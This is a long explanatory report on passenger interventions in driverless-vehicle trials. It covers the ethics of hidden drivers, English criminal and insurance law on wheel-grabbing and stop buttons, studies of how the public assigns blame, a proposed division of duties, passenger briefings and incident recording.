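Research-ethics rules allow deception within limits. The University of Bath permits it only if it is essential to the results, no alternative is possible and the research has strong scientific merit. The University of St Andrews also asks researchers to use as little deception as possible and to explain it to participants as early as they can. Both universities require this explanation, called a debrief. The University of Nottingham's *Ethics* quotes the British Psychological Society's code, under which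 deception is inappropriate if participants are likely to object or feel discomfort or anger when they learn the truth.

Many people would probably not mind learning that a person had been driving, but they might be much angrier to learn that researchers had staged the near-collision that terrified them. Hidden drivers are also harder to justify now that driverless cars carry the public in several cities. One may still be necessary when an experiment requires the car to fail at a precise moment, as in Gothenburg.

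The deception also affects how dangerous an intervention is. A participant who pulls the wheel may be steering against someone who is already driving, perhaps with a poor view from the back seat. The participant's alarm is less likely to be justified than it seems, because a trained human is in control and the obstacle may only be a cardboard box. But the participant doesn't know that, and has the same reason to intervene as a passenger in a real prototype.

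Researchers may therefore conceal who is driving, but they should never lie about whether the stop control works. A fake button would take away the participant's means of withdrawing and leave them unable to stop the car in a real emergency, such as the hidden driver falling ill. If a participant presses the button or says "stop", the hidden driver should stop the car as soon as it is safe, even if this ruins the run.

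Participants should have a working steering wheel and pedals only on a closed track, and only if the study needs to measure how they use them. Researchers should not stage emergencies on a public road, because other road users have not agreed to take part and nobody can debrief them afterwards.

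## Who is legally responsible when a passenger intervenes?

Suppose a passenger in a driverless pilot car in England is sitting beside the empty driver's seat as the car approaches a stopped van at 30 mph. The car would brake in time, but the passenger thinks it hasn't detected the van and pulls the steering wheel. The car swerves into a cyclist and breaks her leg. Under English law, whether the passenger committed a crime and who must compensate the cyclist are separate questions. No English court seems to have decided either question for an automated vehicle, so the answers have to come from two Acts of Parliament and cases about ordinary cars.

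### Does the passenger become the driver?

Some offences, such as dangerous driving, apply only to a person who is driving. The Court of Appeal restated the two-part English test for driving in *R v OFM* (2026). The person must have been "in a substantial sense controlling the movement and direction of the car", and what they did must fall within the ordinary meaning of "driving".

The closest precedent is Jones v Pratt, in which a front passenger saw an animal run into the road, grabbed the wheel and steered the car off the road. The passenger was drunk, according to *Jones v Pratt* (1982), a summary by the London solicitors' association LCCSA. The court held that he had not been driving. *Is it Possible to Lose Status as a Driver and be Reclassified* (Marson and Ferris, 2025) compares this with DPP v Hastings, in which a passenger pulled the wheel to frighten a friend walking beside the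 road and the car injured the friend. The judge held that the passenger had interfered with the driving but had not driven.

In Tyler v Whatmore, a woman in the passenger seat had both hands on the wheel while a man in the driver's seat worked the pedals and gears. The court treated her as a driver and confirmed that a car can have two drivers at once. A passenger who shares the driving is therefore in a different legal position from one who briefly grabs the wheel.

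Based on these cases, the passenger in the pilot car would probably not be a driver. But Marson and Ferris conclude that a passenger who grabs the wheel cannot be the driver while the original driver has not given up control, and the pilot car has no human driver. If the system keeps steering and resists the pull, the passenger is interfering with its driving, much as in Jones v Pratt. If the pull switches the system off, nobody else is in control, and a passenger who then steers round the van and along the street for ten seconds would be hard to describe as anything but a driver.

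*R v OFM* makes it slightly easier to argue that even a short pull on the wheel counts as driving. A man leaned into a parked car and turned the key to warm it up. The car was in gear, and it moved forward and killed a baby. The trial judge ruled that he could not have been driving, but the Court of Appeal sent the question to a jury. It held that a driver need not have effective control, since otherwise careless drivers would stop being drivers whenever they lost control. It also held that intention is relevant but not decisive. However, snatching at the wheel from the next seat differs from starting the engine, which is normally the first step in driving a car.

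Courts elsewhere have been readier to treat the passenger as a driver. In California, a drunk passenger who grabbed the wheel and caused a crash could be guilty of driving under the influence, according to Lowering the Bar's *Just Because You Only Grabbed the Wheel Doesn’t Mean You Weren’t “Driving”* (2011). The state's definition of a driver includes anyone "in actual physical control" of a vehicle. Rhode Island's Supreme Court reached a similar decision in 2017 about a back-seat passenger who turned the wheel and rolled the car over, according to Justia's *State v. Peters*. Moonstone's *Passenger who pulled handbrake held to be ‘driver’ for RAF claim* reports that a South African court treated a passenger who pulled a handbrake as the driver in an injury claim. A frightened passenger who grabs the wheel of a robotaxi could therefore commit a driving offence in California but not in England.

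### Can a passenger commit a crime without driving?

A passenger who is not a driver can commit the offence of interfering with a motor vehicle under section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988. The prosecution must prove that the passenger interfered intentionally and "without lawful authority or reasonable cause", and that the danger would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

The leading case is R v Meeking. During an argument with her husband, who was driving at 60 mph, a woman pulled the handbrake to make him stop, according to Lexisweb. Police Professional's *Criminal Law Week* reports that the rear wheels locked and the car spun into an oncoming vehicle, killing her husband. A jury convicted her of manslaughter based on the section 22A offence. Her lawyers argued that the offence did not cover this kind of interference, but the appeal judges disagreed because she had deliberately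 interfered with a mechanical part of the car in an obviously dangerous way, according to LCCSA's *R v Caroline Meeking* (2012).

The steering is a mechanical part, so pulling the wheel would count as interference with the vehicle, while shouting would not. In *R v Maxwell* (2014), the Court of Appeal quoted the Meeking judges' view that distracting a driver is not interference with the vehicle. Maxwell was one of three passengers in a taxi that hit two parked cars. The driver accused him of grabbing the wheel while another man held the driver by the neck. Maxwell said the driver was doing up to 70 mph and that he had only tried to open his door to make the driver slow down. The court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that interfering with the driver was enough to convict.

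The passenger in the pilot car will therefore have to rely mainly on having had reasonable cause. Meeking pulled the handbrake during a quarrel, whereas this passenger was trying to prevent a crash. The danger turned out not to be real, but a mistaken belief can still be reasonable, and a passenger cannot see whether the system has detected the van. A prosecutor would ask why the passenger did not press the stop control instead, which is a fair question if staff had explained the control before the ride, but less so if the passenger had to find it on a touchscreen.

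If a court treated the passenger as a driver, the passenger could raise the defence of necessity, which in driving cases usually takes the form of duress of circumstances. The defence requires that the passenger reasonably believed they had to act to avoid death or serious injury, and that a sober person of reasonable firmness might have responded in the same way. It can still succeed if the belief was reasonable but mistaken, though it fails if the passenger wildly overreacted. The defence would be much stronger for a passenger who feared hitting a van at 30 mph than for one who grabbed the wheel because a shuttle was about to hit a bollard at 5 mph.

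Parliament has also widened the separate offence of tampering with a vehicle. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that, since 1 January 2026, the vehicle's "mechanism" has included automated driving equipment and its software. The change mostly concerns people who alter the system, so a passenger who pulls the wheel in a panic is unlikely to be its main target.

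### Who compensates the cyclist?

The cyclist has done nothing wrong, and her simplest route to compensation is the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place, the Act makes the insurer liable to anyone who suffers damage. She does not have to prove that the developer, the operator or the passenger was at fault. According to Goudkamp, a legal scholar, this part of the Act has applied in England, Wales and Scotland, but not Northern Ireland, since 21 April 2021.

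The insurer could dispute whether the car was still driving itself once the passenger pulled the wheel. Under section 8, a vehicle is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it and no individual needs to monitor it. If the system kept steering against the pull, the car was arguably still driving itself. If the system switched off, the insurer could argue that a human was controlling the car when it hit the cyclist. Her lawyers could reply that the Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, and that a system that gives up the steering when anyone pulls the wheel has helped to cause the swerve. Until a court decides, the cyclist's easiest claim may depend on how the developer programmed the override.

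If that claim fails, she has to prove negligence. Courts judge someone in a sudden emergency by what a reasonable person would have done with the same knowledge and the same time, which here is about a second. The passenger might well not be negligent, and even if they were, they might have no insurance or savings to pay her.

She could also sue the operator for seating a member of the public next to a working steering wheel. In *Pipher v. Parsell*, an American case summarised by Casebriefs, a passenger grabbed a truck's steering wheel twice. The second time, the truck hit a tree and another passenger was injured. The court held that a driver may be negligent for failing to prevent foreseeable interference. An English court would not have to follow this decision, but the reasoning fits an operator that changed nothing after one wheel-grabbing incident.

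The developer may share the responsibility. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that advise on reforming British law, recommended safeguards against unwitting takeovers by the person in the driver's seat in their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022). A car might check that the person is looking at the road, for example, or ignore steering inputs below a certain force. If a developer left out such safeguards and a light tug from the passenger seat caused the swerve, the developer would find it harder to blame the passenger.

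The 2018 Act leaves other people's liability unchanged, and an insurer that pays the cyclist under the Act can then try to recover the money from anyone else who was legally responsible, including the passenger.

An injured passenger who was partly to blame can still claim, but a court can reduce the award. If the court valued a broken wrist at £10,000 and held the passenger 60 per cent responsible, they would receive £4,000. A stricter rule applies to a person in charge of the vehicle whose negligence in letting it start driving itself was the whole cause of the accident. *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (Johnson, 2023) explains that this person gets nothing from the insurer, though the insurer remains liable to everyone else. The stricter rule should not apply to an ordinary passenger, who does not decide when the automation starts.

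### Do the two Acts cover trials?

The 2018 Act does not cover a typical trial with a safety driver. It applies only if the vehicle is "driving itself" and is on a government list of vehicles that can safely and lawfully drive themselves. A vehicle that needs somebody to monitor it is not "driving itself". A prototype would normally fail both conditions, but a car in one of the new driverless pilots has to be on the list.

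The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is more ambitious, but most of it is not yet in force. It largely follows the two Commissions' scheme, which makes an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody aboard has to be ready to drive. Other journeys have a user-in-charge, who can reach the controls and must be fit to drive but is not responsible for the driving while the system is on. The system can issue a transition demand, a clear request to take over that gives the user-in-charge time to respond.

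Under one exception in the 2024 Act, the user-in-charge can lose this protection if the vehicle is outside its authorised locations or circumstances because of deliberate interference with its equipment that they carried out or knew about. A user-in-charge who watches a friend disable a sensor to keep the automation running could therefore be responsible for what the car does next.

Most of the Act's part on passenger service permits is already in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Restrictions on marketing a vehicle as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. The rules on users-in-charge are due in late 2027 with the rest of the Act.

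| Vehicle | Does the 2018 Act's insurance rule apply? | Do the 2024 Act's user-in-charge rules apply? | Who answers for how the vehicle drives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial car with a safety driver | No, because someone has to monitor it | No | The safety driver and the trialling organisation |
| Driverless pilot car, October 2026 | Yes, while it is driving itself | No, because they are not in force | The operator, under the conditions of its permit and special order |
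| Authorised vehicle, after the rest of the 2024 Act takes effect | Yes, while it is driving itself | Only if the journey needs a user-in-charge | The authorised self-driving entity, with a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge |

This leaves the cyclist worse protected against the less mature vehicle. She may be able to claim directly from the insurer of a listed pilot car that injures her, without proving fault, but if a prototype with a safety driver injures her in the same way, she has to prove that somebody was negligent.

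### If the danger was real

If the system had missed the van and would have hit it, the passenger's defence to a criminal charge would be only somewhat stronger, because it already depended on what they reasonably believed. But a jury will find that belief easier to accept if the car's recordings show that it never began to brake.

The insurer has less to dispute in this version, because the system's failure helped cause the accident. After paying the cyclist, it would have good reason to pursue the developer and little reason to pursue the passenger.

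The passenger could still be negligent if they had an obviously safer option. With the van two seconds away, a stop request would have come too late, so swerving might have been the only way to avoid the van. But a passenger who could see the cyclist and had four or five seconds to act should have pressed the stop control.

The main difficulty is proving which version of events happened. The company holds the recordings, and it may have to predict what its own software would have done if nobody had touched the wheel. The passenger and the cyclist both have reason to want that prediction checked independently.

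### If a safety driver was aboard

The passenger's legal position is clearer when there is a safety driver, because the passenger is then interfering with a human driver. The English cases strongly support treating the person who intervenes as a passenger rather than as a driver, as does a European ruling of 12 February 2026 described in Clyde & Co's *Compulsory motor insurance* (2026).

In a Dutch case, a minibus passenger pulled the handbrake at about 45 mph. Another passenger died and the driver was seriously injured. The minibus's compulsory insurance did not cover the driver's injuries, but he claimed on it by arguing that the passenger's act had made him, the driver, a third party. He won in the first court in 2020 but lost on appeal, and the Dutch supreme court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in July 2024. The EU court held that the interference did not change either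 man's status as driver or passenger. The ruling concerns insurance rather than crime and does not bind British courts, but Clyde & Co consider it relevant to British motor insurance.

A court judgment published by the National Archives quotes a textbook on people who supervise learner drivers. The textbook suggests that a supervisor who briefly takes over the steering may count as driving, because taking over is one of a supervisor's main duties. The same argument applies to a safety driver, whose job is to take over, but not to the passenger in the next seat.

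The safety driver is not automatically to blame for the cyclist's injury, because a sudden grab of the wheel may leave no time to respond. But if the passenger had already reached for the wheel once, a careful safety driver would have stopped the car and moved the passenger to the back. The organisation running the trial is normally liable for its employee's negligence and for its own negligence in deciding who sits where. According to Digital Policy Alert, the government also requires safety drivers in British pilot services to hold a taxi or private hire licence.

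If the passenger alone was negligent, the cyclist could have trouble getting compensation. The 2018 Act does not apply, and the trial's motor policy may cover the organisation and its safety drivers but not a passenger's own liability. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, might not help if the passenger did not count as a driver. An organisation can avoid this problem by buying a policy that expressly covers injuries passengers cause by interfering.

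### If the passenger only pressed the stop control

A passenger who presses a stop control is not driving in any ordinary sense, because the system still steers and brakes. Accusing the passenger of interfering "without lawful authority" would also be odd when the operator provided the control and explained when to use it. An honest false alarm should therefore not be a crime.

Pressing the stop control as a joke is different, because the operator's permission covers emergencies. Whether it was a crime would depend on how obvious the danger was, which depends partly on the speed of the road. The type of control may also matter, since a button that works the brakes directly, as on the Las Vegas shuttle, is closer to the handbrake in Meeking than a touchscreen request to pull over is.

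If the cyclist was riding behind the car and hit it when it stopped, the 2018 Act would probably apply, because the car was driving itself throughout. The insurer could ask the court to reduce her compensation by arguing that she was following too closely. The insurer would have little basis for a claim against a passenger who had used a safety control as instructed.

### Does anyone have to intervene?

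English law does not generally require people to rescue strangers, so a passenger who sees the van and does nothing has probably broken no law. But the safety driver is there to intervene, so failing to brake for a van they could see may be both negligent and criminal.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered a person between these extremes, the user-in-charge. In their consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2020), which ran from December 2020 to March 2021, they asked whether this person should have to respond to events when the system has not issued a transition demand.

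Several countries and organisations have said that users should respond to some events even if the system does not ask them to. SAE International expects a Level 3 user whose tyre bursts to turn on the hazard lights and pull onto the shoulder. German law requires the user to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system's conditions of use no longer apply, and German legislators gave road signs and bad weather as examples. France requires users to respond to police officers and emergency vehicles. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended a similar duty that also covered mechanical failures.

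The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had "grave reservations" about all of these. People who are allowed to look away from the road may not see a sign, and those who are deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. Even attentive drivers often handle burst tyres badly, typically by panicking and braking hard. Crashes involving burst tyres killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. The Commissions also feared that developers would list whatever events their systems could not handle, and then blame the human when the system failed.

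The great majority of respondents agreed that a user-in-charge should only have to react to a transition demand. Some argued that nobody could notice unusual events outside while doing other things, and others said the system was better placed to handle an emergency. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders agreed in principle but said the system might not notice, for example, a small fire in the cabin. The Commissions accepted that the user-in-charge and other passengers should respond appropriately to a fire, but did not regard this as part of driving.

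They concluded that a system should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the person responds only to a clear and timely transition demand. The system does not have to cope with a meteor strike or a plane landing on the motorway, but it must recognise more common problems that it cannot handle, such as floods and emergency vehicles, and issue a transition demand in time. A user-in-charge who ignores the demand becomes responsible for the driving when the time to respond runs out, whether or not they have touched the controls.

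If a qualified person in the driver's seat does not have to watch for danger, it would be unreasonable to expect a passenger in the back to do so. However, the Commissions were deciding what a vehicle may rely on, not whether somebody who clearly sees a child in front of the car, and has a stop button within reach, ought to press it. Morally, that person should, but a legal duty would punish people for freezing and might encourage others to press the button whenever they have any doubt.

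### What can rider terms and consent forms change?

Rider terms that forbid touching the wheel, like Waymo's, can affect a later court case. A passenger who had read this rule and knew where the stop button was would find it harder to show that grabbing the wheel was reasonable. But a passenger may still have reasonable cause to break the rule if the system has failed and nobody is steering.

A form the passenger signs cannot reduce the cyclist's rights, because the cyclist never agreed to it. It also cannot make the passenger the driver, because that depends on what the passenger did.

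Waivers of the passenger's own rights are also weak in Britain. The 2018 Act prevents insurers from limiting their liability under it through a policy term "or in any other way", apart from some cases involving altered or outdated software, so a consent form in which a pilot passenger gave up the right to claim would not be effective. For trials outside the 2018 Act, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a passenger who willingly accepts the risk of negligent driving can still claim for it. Signing a form that says the car is a prototype does not mean that a volunteer has agreed to the organisation being careless.

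An operator might instead try to make passengers repay any losses that follow an intervention. A court could refuse to enforce an unfair term against a consumer, and a term that covered honest use of the stop control would probably be unfair. Even an unenforceable term could make passengers hesitate to press the button, as the threat of a ban might.

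## How should duties be divided before a trial begins?

Small print written weeks before a ride can make a passenger hesitate to press the stop button. Where passengers sit, what the button does and who answers a call also affect how an intervention turns out. A trialling organisation can settle all of these before the first ride, and should write down who is responsible for each.

Responsibility should follow knowledge and the ability to act. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, trace this principle to Aristotle, who held that people are responsible only if they control what they do and know what they are doing. Knowledge should include whatever someone could reasonably have discovered; otherwise, developers could avoid responsibility by not testing their vehicles. For example, a developer that never tested its stop button in manual mode may not know that it fails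 there, but could easily have found out, whereas a passenger could not.

### Whom the public blames

Public opinion follows this principle only in part. Zhai, Wang and Liu ran seven online experiments, six in China and one in South Korea, with a total of 2,668 people. Participants read about a vehicle that hit and injured a pedestrian. The occupant was either the owner of a private driverless car or a passenger in a robotaxi or an ordinary taxi. Participants learned that the driverless vehicles had no steering wheel or pedals. In most of the experiments, they divided ten points of responsibility between the occupant and another party, such as the manufacturer or the taxi driver.

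Participants held robotaxi passengers more responsible for a crash than taxi passengers, although neither were driving. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations across the five pooled experiments. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average robotaxi passenger would be held more responsible than about three-quarters of taxi passengers. The pattern held even when participants imagined being the passenger. It disappeared only when the vehicle crashed on its way to collect the passenger.

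Participants thought that someone who gets into a driverless car should be more prepared to foresee an accident, and this explained part of the difference. They did not think that robotaxi passengers had more control. Their expectation is partly reasonable, because riding in a new kind of vehicle is a choice, but that choice gives the passenger no way to prevent a particular crash. A consent form that warns of collisions could make matters worse, because it would help passengers foresee a crash, which participants held against them, without giving them any control over it.

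*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) is about people in the driver's seat, so its results are more relevant to safety drivers than to passengers. In the study, 250 people read about Robyn, whose partially automated car suddenly signalled her to take over and then crashed. Robyn was paying attention in some versions and choosing a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming in others.

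Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame her less. The researchers estimate that participants rated Robyn's responsibility about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale. They blamed her about as much for daydreaming as for deliberately reading the news. Many reasoned that she had agreed to supervise the car, which is also a fair point about a safety driver. But about 200 of the 250 participants had rarely or never driven such a car, and may not have known how hard it is to stay alert while a machine drives.

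A third study, *Human and machine drivers* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2023), also supports the principle. In it, 1,657 people in China and South Korea judged imaginary crashes based on a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The human in the car was a supervisor, a backup driver or a mere passenger. Participants assigned less responsibility to the human as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control. The public does take control into account, but still doesn't treat a robotaxi passenger like a taxi passenger.

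*When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that people held the test driver more responsible than the manufacturer for a crash in which both the driver and the automated system made mistakes, though they still held the manufacturer partly responsible.

A stop button might also change how people judge a passenger. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with a main driver and a backup, each of which could be a human or a machine. When the backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, participants rated its blame at over 80, compared with about 20 for the main driver, and it made little difference which of them was human. But when both failed to avoid the pedestrian, a machine with a human backup was blamed less than a machine driving alone, with a rating of about 60 compared with 76.

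Nobody seems to have tested whether a passenger with a stop button has the same effect on blame as a human backup. If the effect is the same, fitting the button could shift blame from the developer to a passenger who did not press it. Trial documents should therefore state that passengers may press the button but have no duty to. All these studies used imaginary crashes, so they show how strangers react to a short description rather than how a court or an investigator would decide.

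### Who owes what

TRL's *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials*, 2021 guidance for organisations running trials in the UK, makes the trialling organisation responsible for the trial's safety. According to the guidance, landowners and local authorities are likely to ask for the route assessment and emergency plan, and insurers are likely to ask for details of safety driver training and the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

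Passengers hardly feature in TRL's emergency planning. Its list of people to involve includes the trial team, the landowner, the police and the fire service, but not passengers. They appear mainly in the chapter on research ethics, as participants who need an information sheet and a consent form.

The table below fills that gap. Its entries on safety cases, emergency plans, ethical review and insurance checks largely follow TRL. Those on the stop control and passengers are proposals based on the principle above.

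| Who | Before the trial | During a ride | After an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the stop control in every driving mode and discloses its limits | Warns the trialling organisation of any new fault | Hands over the vehicle's data and corrects faults |
| Trialling organisation | Writes the safety case and emergency plan, trains staff, decides who sits where and briefs passengers | Provides enough staff and suspends rides if conditions become unsafe | Investigates, reports and decides whether rides can resume |
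| Safety driver or attendant | Practises responding to warnings and unexpected stops | Watches the road, acts on danger and looks after passengers once stopped | Records what happened the same day |
| Remote supervisor | Practises with as many vehicles as the job will involve | Answers passengers, gets help and checks that it is safe to restart | Saves the call and the times of each action |
| Ethics committee | Reviews the risks, briefing and consent form, and can refuse approval | No duty | Reviews serious incidents and any change to the study |
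| Insurer | Checks the safety evidence and states whether the policy covers harm caused by passengers | No duty | Handles claims without penalising honest stops |
| Regulator or road authority | Examines the plans and grants or refuses any permission it controls | Passes on news of roadworks and closures | Studies the reports and warns other trials |
| Passenger | Listens to the briefing and mentions any help they need | Wears a seat belt if there is one and leaves the driving controls alone | Tells staff what they saw, if willing |

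The developer's first duty is to provide evidence that a passenger's stop control is reliable enough to count as a safety measure, including evidence of what happens if the passenger and safety driver act at once. Trials already provide evidence of reliability for a safety driver's override, and BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* covers it.

An ethics committee can examine a trial's safety as well as its consent form. TRL recommends a full committee with at least one independent member when members of the public will ride in the vehicle and give their views. At Greenwich, the committee asked for a crash-safety review of the modified vehicle and detailed evidence that safety drivers had practised with faults that engineers introduced deliberately. A committee could also ask for someone to test the stop button from the back seat.

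TRL also advises organisations to rehearse an emergency before the trial and to appoint a deputy for every important role. Rehearsals often reveal wrong names and telephone numbers in the plan. One rehearsal should start with a passenger pressing stop, to show whether the person meant to respond knows about it.

### What to tell passengers, and what to ask of them

A passenger can remember only a few instructions in an emergency, so the spoken briefing should be short. For a shuttle with an attendant on a 15 mph route, it might go as follows:

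> This shuttle is still being tested, and I'm here to supervise it. It may brake later than you would. If you think it's about to hit something, shout "Stop!" or press the red button. It will take about three seconds to stop, so hold on. Please don't open the doors while we're moving. Once we've stopped, wait for me to tell you it's safe to get out, unless there's smoke or fire. You don't have to watch the road, and you won't be in trouble for an honest mistake. If you want to get off early, just ask.

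The passenger briefing takes less than a minute to read aloud. In a car with a steering wheel, it should tell passengers not to touch the wheel or pedals. If no staff are aboard, it should explain who answers calls and how long an answer usually takes.

Each passenger should then press the button once while the vehicle is parked. Telling passengers about the button may not be enough, because people in a hurry may reach for familiar controls, as they did in the Japanese simulator. A practice press might also satisfy some of the curiosity that led the Berlin riders to stop their shuttle.

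Staff should check that passengers have understood what they were told. The Greenwich consent form included questions to test whether participants had understood the risks. A better question just before departure is "What will you do if you think we're about to crash?" If someone answers "grab the wheel", staff should explain again and seat that person in the back.

Written information still matters for consent. TRL lists what it should contain, including the purpose of the trial, what participants will have to do, the risks and how the organisation will use the results. The list does not specifically mention how to stop the vehicle or end the ride, so organisations should add both. On a pilot bus, where people board at ordinary stops, organisations will have to give most of this information through a recorded announcement and a clear label.

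The organisation running a trial can fairly ask passengers to wear a seat belt, leave the driving controls alone, follow instructions after a stop and not press the button for fun, because none of these requires knowledge of automated driving. Asking them to stay awake, watch for hazards or judge whether the system has failed is unfair. Those are a safety driver's duties, and passengers have neither the training nor the view to perform them and are not paid to do so. The organisation can check whether it is relying on passengers in this way by asking if the safety case would still hold with all of them asleep.

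### When remote supervisors step in

When a vehicle has no staff aboard, someone outside has to notice that a passenger has stopped it. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to act as a remote supervisor. Participants watched simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes each, and called in an imaginary colleague whenever a vehicle seemed stuck. The screen showed the road ahead of each vehicle, how long it had been stationary and a short message explaining why. A coloured border normally turned amber after ten seconds.

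Participants intervened more often when Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected participants to miss vehicles that needed help without it. The alert seems to have reassured participants that the system had registered the delay. Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, with a correlation of 0.83.

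The message had the strongest effect. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when it included a request for help, and left the vehicle alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting on or off. Those stops were long, and participants could not see what was happening inside. Some participants asked for cabin cameras or progress updates.

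A shuttle that a frightened passenger has stopped may look to a remote supervisor much like one that is letting somebody off. If the message reads only "Stopped at passenger's request", most supervisors will probably wait. After an emergency stop request, the message should state explicitly that help is needed, and the system should open the intercom and cabin camera at once. The exact percentages may not carry over to a real control room, because the participants were watching videos and had no frightened passengers to talk to.

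### A stopped shuttle and a van

Suppose a driverless shuttle in a trial is travelling at 15 mph with a remote supervisor but no attendant on board. A passenger thinks it is about to hit a cyclist and presses stop. The shuttle would have avoided the cyclist, but it stops in its lane and a van runs into the back of it. Who failed in their duty depends on facts the passenger could not have known.

In one version, the shuttle's brake lights do not come on when a passenger requests a stop. A van is 10 metres behind, travelling at the same speed. The shuttle brakes gently, at 2.4 metres per second squared, and stops in just over 9 metres, so the van driver has about 19 metres to stop. With working brake lights, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs less than 15 metres. Without them, the driver takes 2.5 seconds to realise that the shuttle is stopping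 and hits it at nearly 10 mph.

The developer failed here by not testing the lights together with the stop control. The trialling organisation also failed if it accepted the vehicle without asking for that test. The passenger used the control as intended.

Now suppose the lights work, but the shuttle stops just beyond a bend for 90 seconds. The supervisor, who is watching nine vehicles, sees the message "Stopped at passenger's request" and takes no action. A van comes round the bend at 30 mph, and its driver can see only 25 metres ahead but needs about 38 to stop.

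The van driver was going too fast for the bend, but the trial was also at fault. Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road* notes that operators of British pilots must have effective systems for detecting and responding to problems during journeys. A system that classes a shuttle stranded in a traffic lane as routine does not meet that requirement. The trialling organisation bears the main responsibility because it chose the message and the number of vehicles per supervisor. The supervisor would bear it if the message had been a request for help and they had ignored it without good reason.

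In the last version, there is no cyclist, and a passenger who has heard the briefing presses the button because a friend dares them to. The lights come on and the supervisor responds within seconds, but the van hits the shuttle because its driver was following too closely. The passenger broke a fair rule and shares the blame with the van driver. If passengers had already made several joke stops on that route and the organisation had done nothing, it would have failed too.

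### One body to answer for the trial

Dividing duties among eight parties could leave nobody answerable. After the collision beyond the bend, the supervisor could blame the message, the developer could say the trialling organisation had approved it, and the organisation could say it relied on the developer's advice. The injured passenger would have to work out which of them was right without having any of the data.

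The trialling organisation should be the one body that answers for the whole trial, whoever made the mistake, because it chooses the vehicle, route, staff and passengers and can cancel the trial if anything is missing. If someone is injured, it should deal with that person, explain publicly what happened and suspend rides, then pursue the developer or anyone else who failed in their duties. Being answerable does not mean the organisation is solely to blame, and it does not settle who is legally liable.

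Naming a single responsible body may lead others to take less care. A small council or university might also lack the expertise to examine a developer's software, and would then be held responsible for faults it could not have found. The contract should therefore require the developer to disclose known faults, supply data after an incident and bear the cost of its own mistakes. An organisation that cannot get those terms should not run the trial.

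Some developers might accept more responsibility. Zhai and colleagues note that Volvo and Audi have publicly promised to take full responsibility for crashes that their driverless cars cause. Such a promise would help in a trial, but it would not cover crashes caused by a bad briefing or an overworked supervisor.

The passenger should know the accountable body's name and how to contact it. One person in that body should have the authority to suspend rides, with a deputy to cover absences. If the developer also runs the trial, someone from outside the company should join any investigation, because the company would otherwise be judging its own software and management.

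### Recording interventions

The three versions of the van collision look the same from the roadside, so the trial needs records that show which one occurred. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) describes a survey about an imaginary girl called Molly, who is hit by an empty self-driving vehicle with no witnesses. Most respondents believed that such vehicles would stop, call the police and record the crash, although not all of them could at the time. ITU adds that data on near collisions would make such records more useful.

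A trial with passengers has witnesses, but they may not have seen the van behind or know who pressed the button. For every intervention, the organisation should record:

- who acted, what they did and when
- the vehicle's speed and position, and what the system had detected
- when the brakes and brake lights came on
- what staff saw on their screens and how they responded
- what the passenger thought was about to happen
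- any injury or close call that followed

These records should cover button presses, shouted warnings and attempts to grab the wheel. TRL suggests combining the procedure for incidents with one for near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. A harmless false alarm is neither an incident nor a near miss, so the organisation needs a separate category for passenger interventions.

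Staff should speak to the passenger the same day and explain that an honest mistake carries no penalty. They should ask what the passenger saw before showing them any recording, because the video could change the passenger's memory. The privacy notice should state who can see cabin footage and how long the organisation keeps it.

After an intervention, somebody has to judge whether the vehicle would have crashed without it. An outside reviewer should check the developer's answer, at least in serious or disputed cases. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* describes an independent investigation function and powers to monitor safety data as part of the future system for authorised vehicles. An organisation testing a prototype will have to arrange its own review.

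Some cases will remain unclear, and the organisation should count them separately. Suppose passengers stop a shuttle 12 times, and the reviewer finds that one stop prevented a crash, nine were false alarms and two could have been either. Between 8 and 25 per cent of the stops were justified. If the organisation counted both unclear stops as false alarms, it would report 8 per cent, and readers would not know that the figure could be as high as 25.

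TRL suggests that organisations publish regular reports during a trial. These should include the number of rides, the number of each kind of intervention and the reviewer's findings, so that the next organisation can base its controls and briefings on evidence from real passengers.
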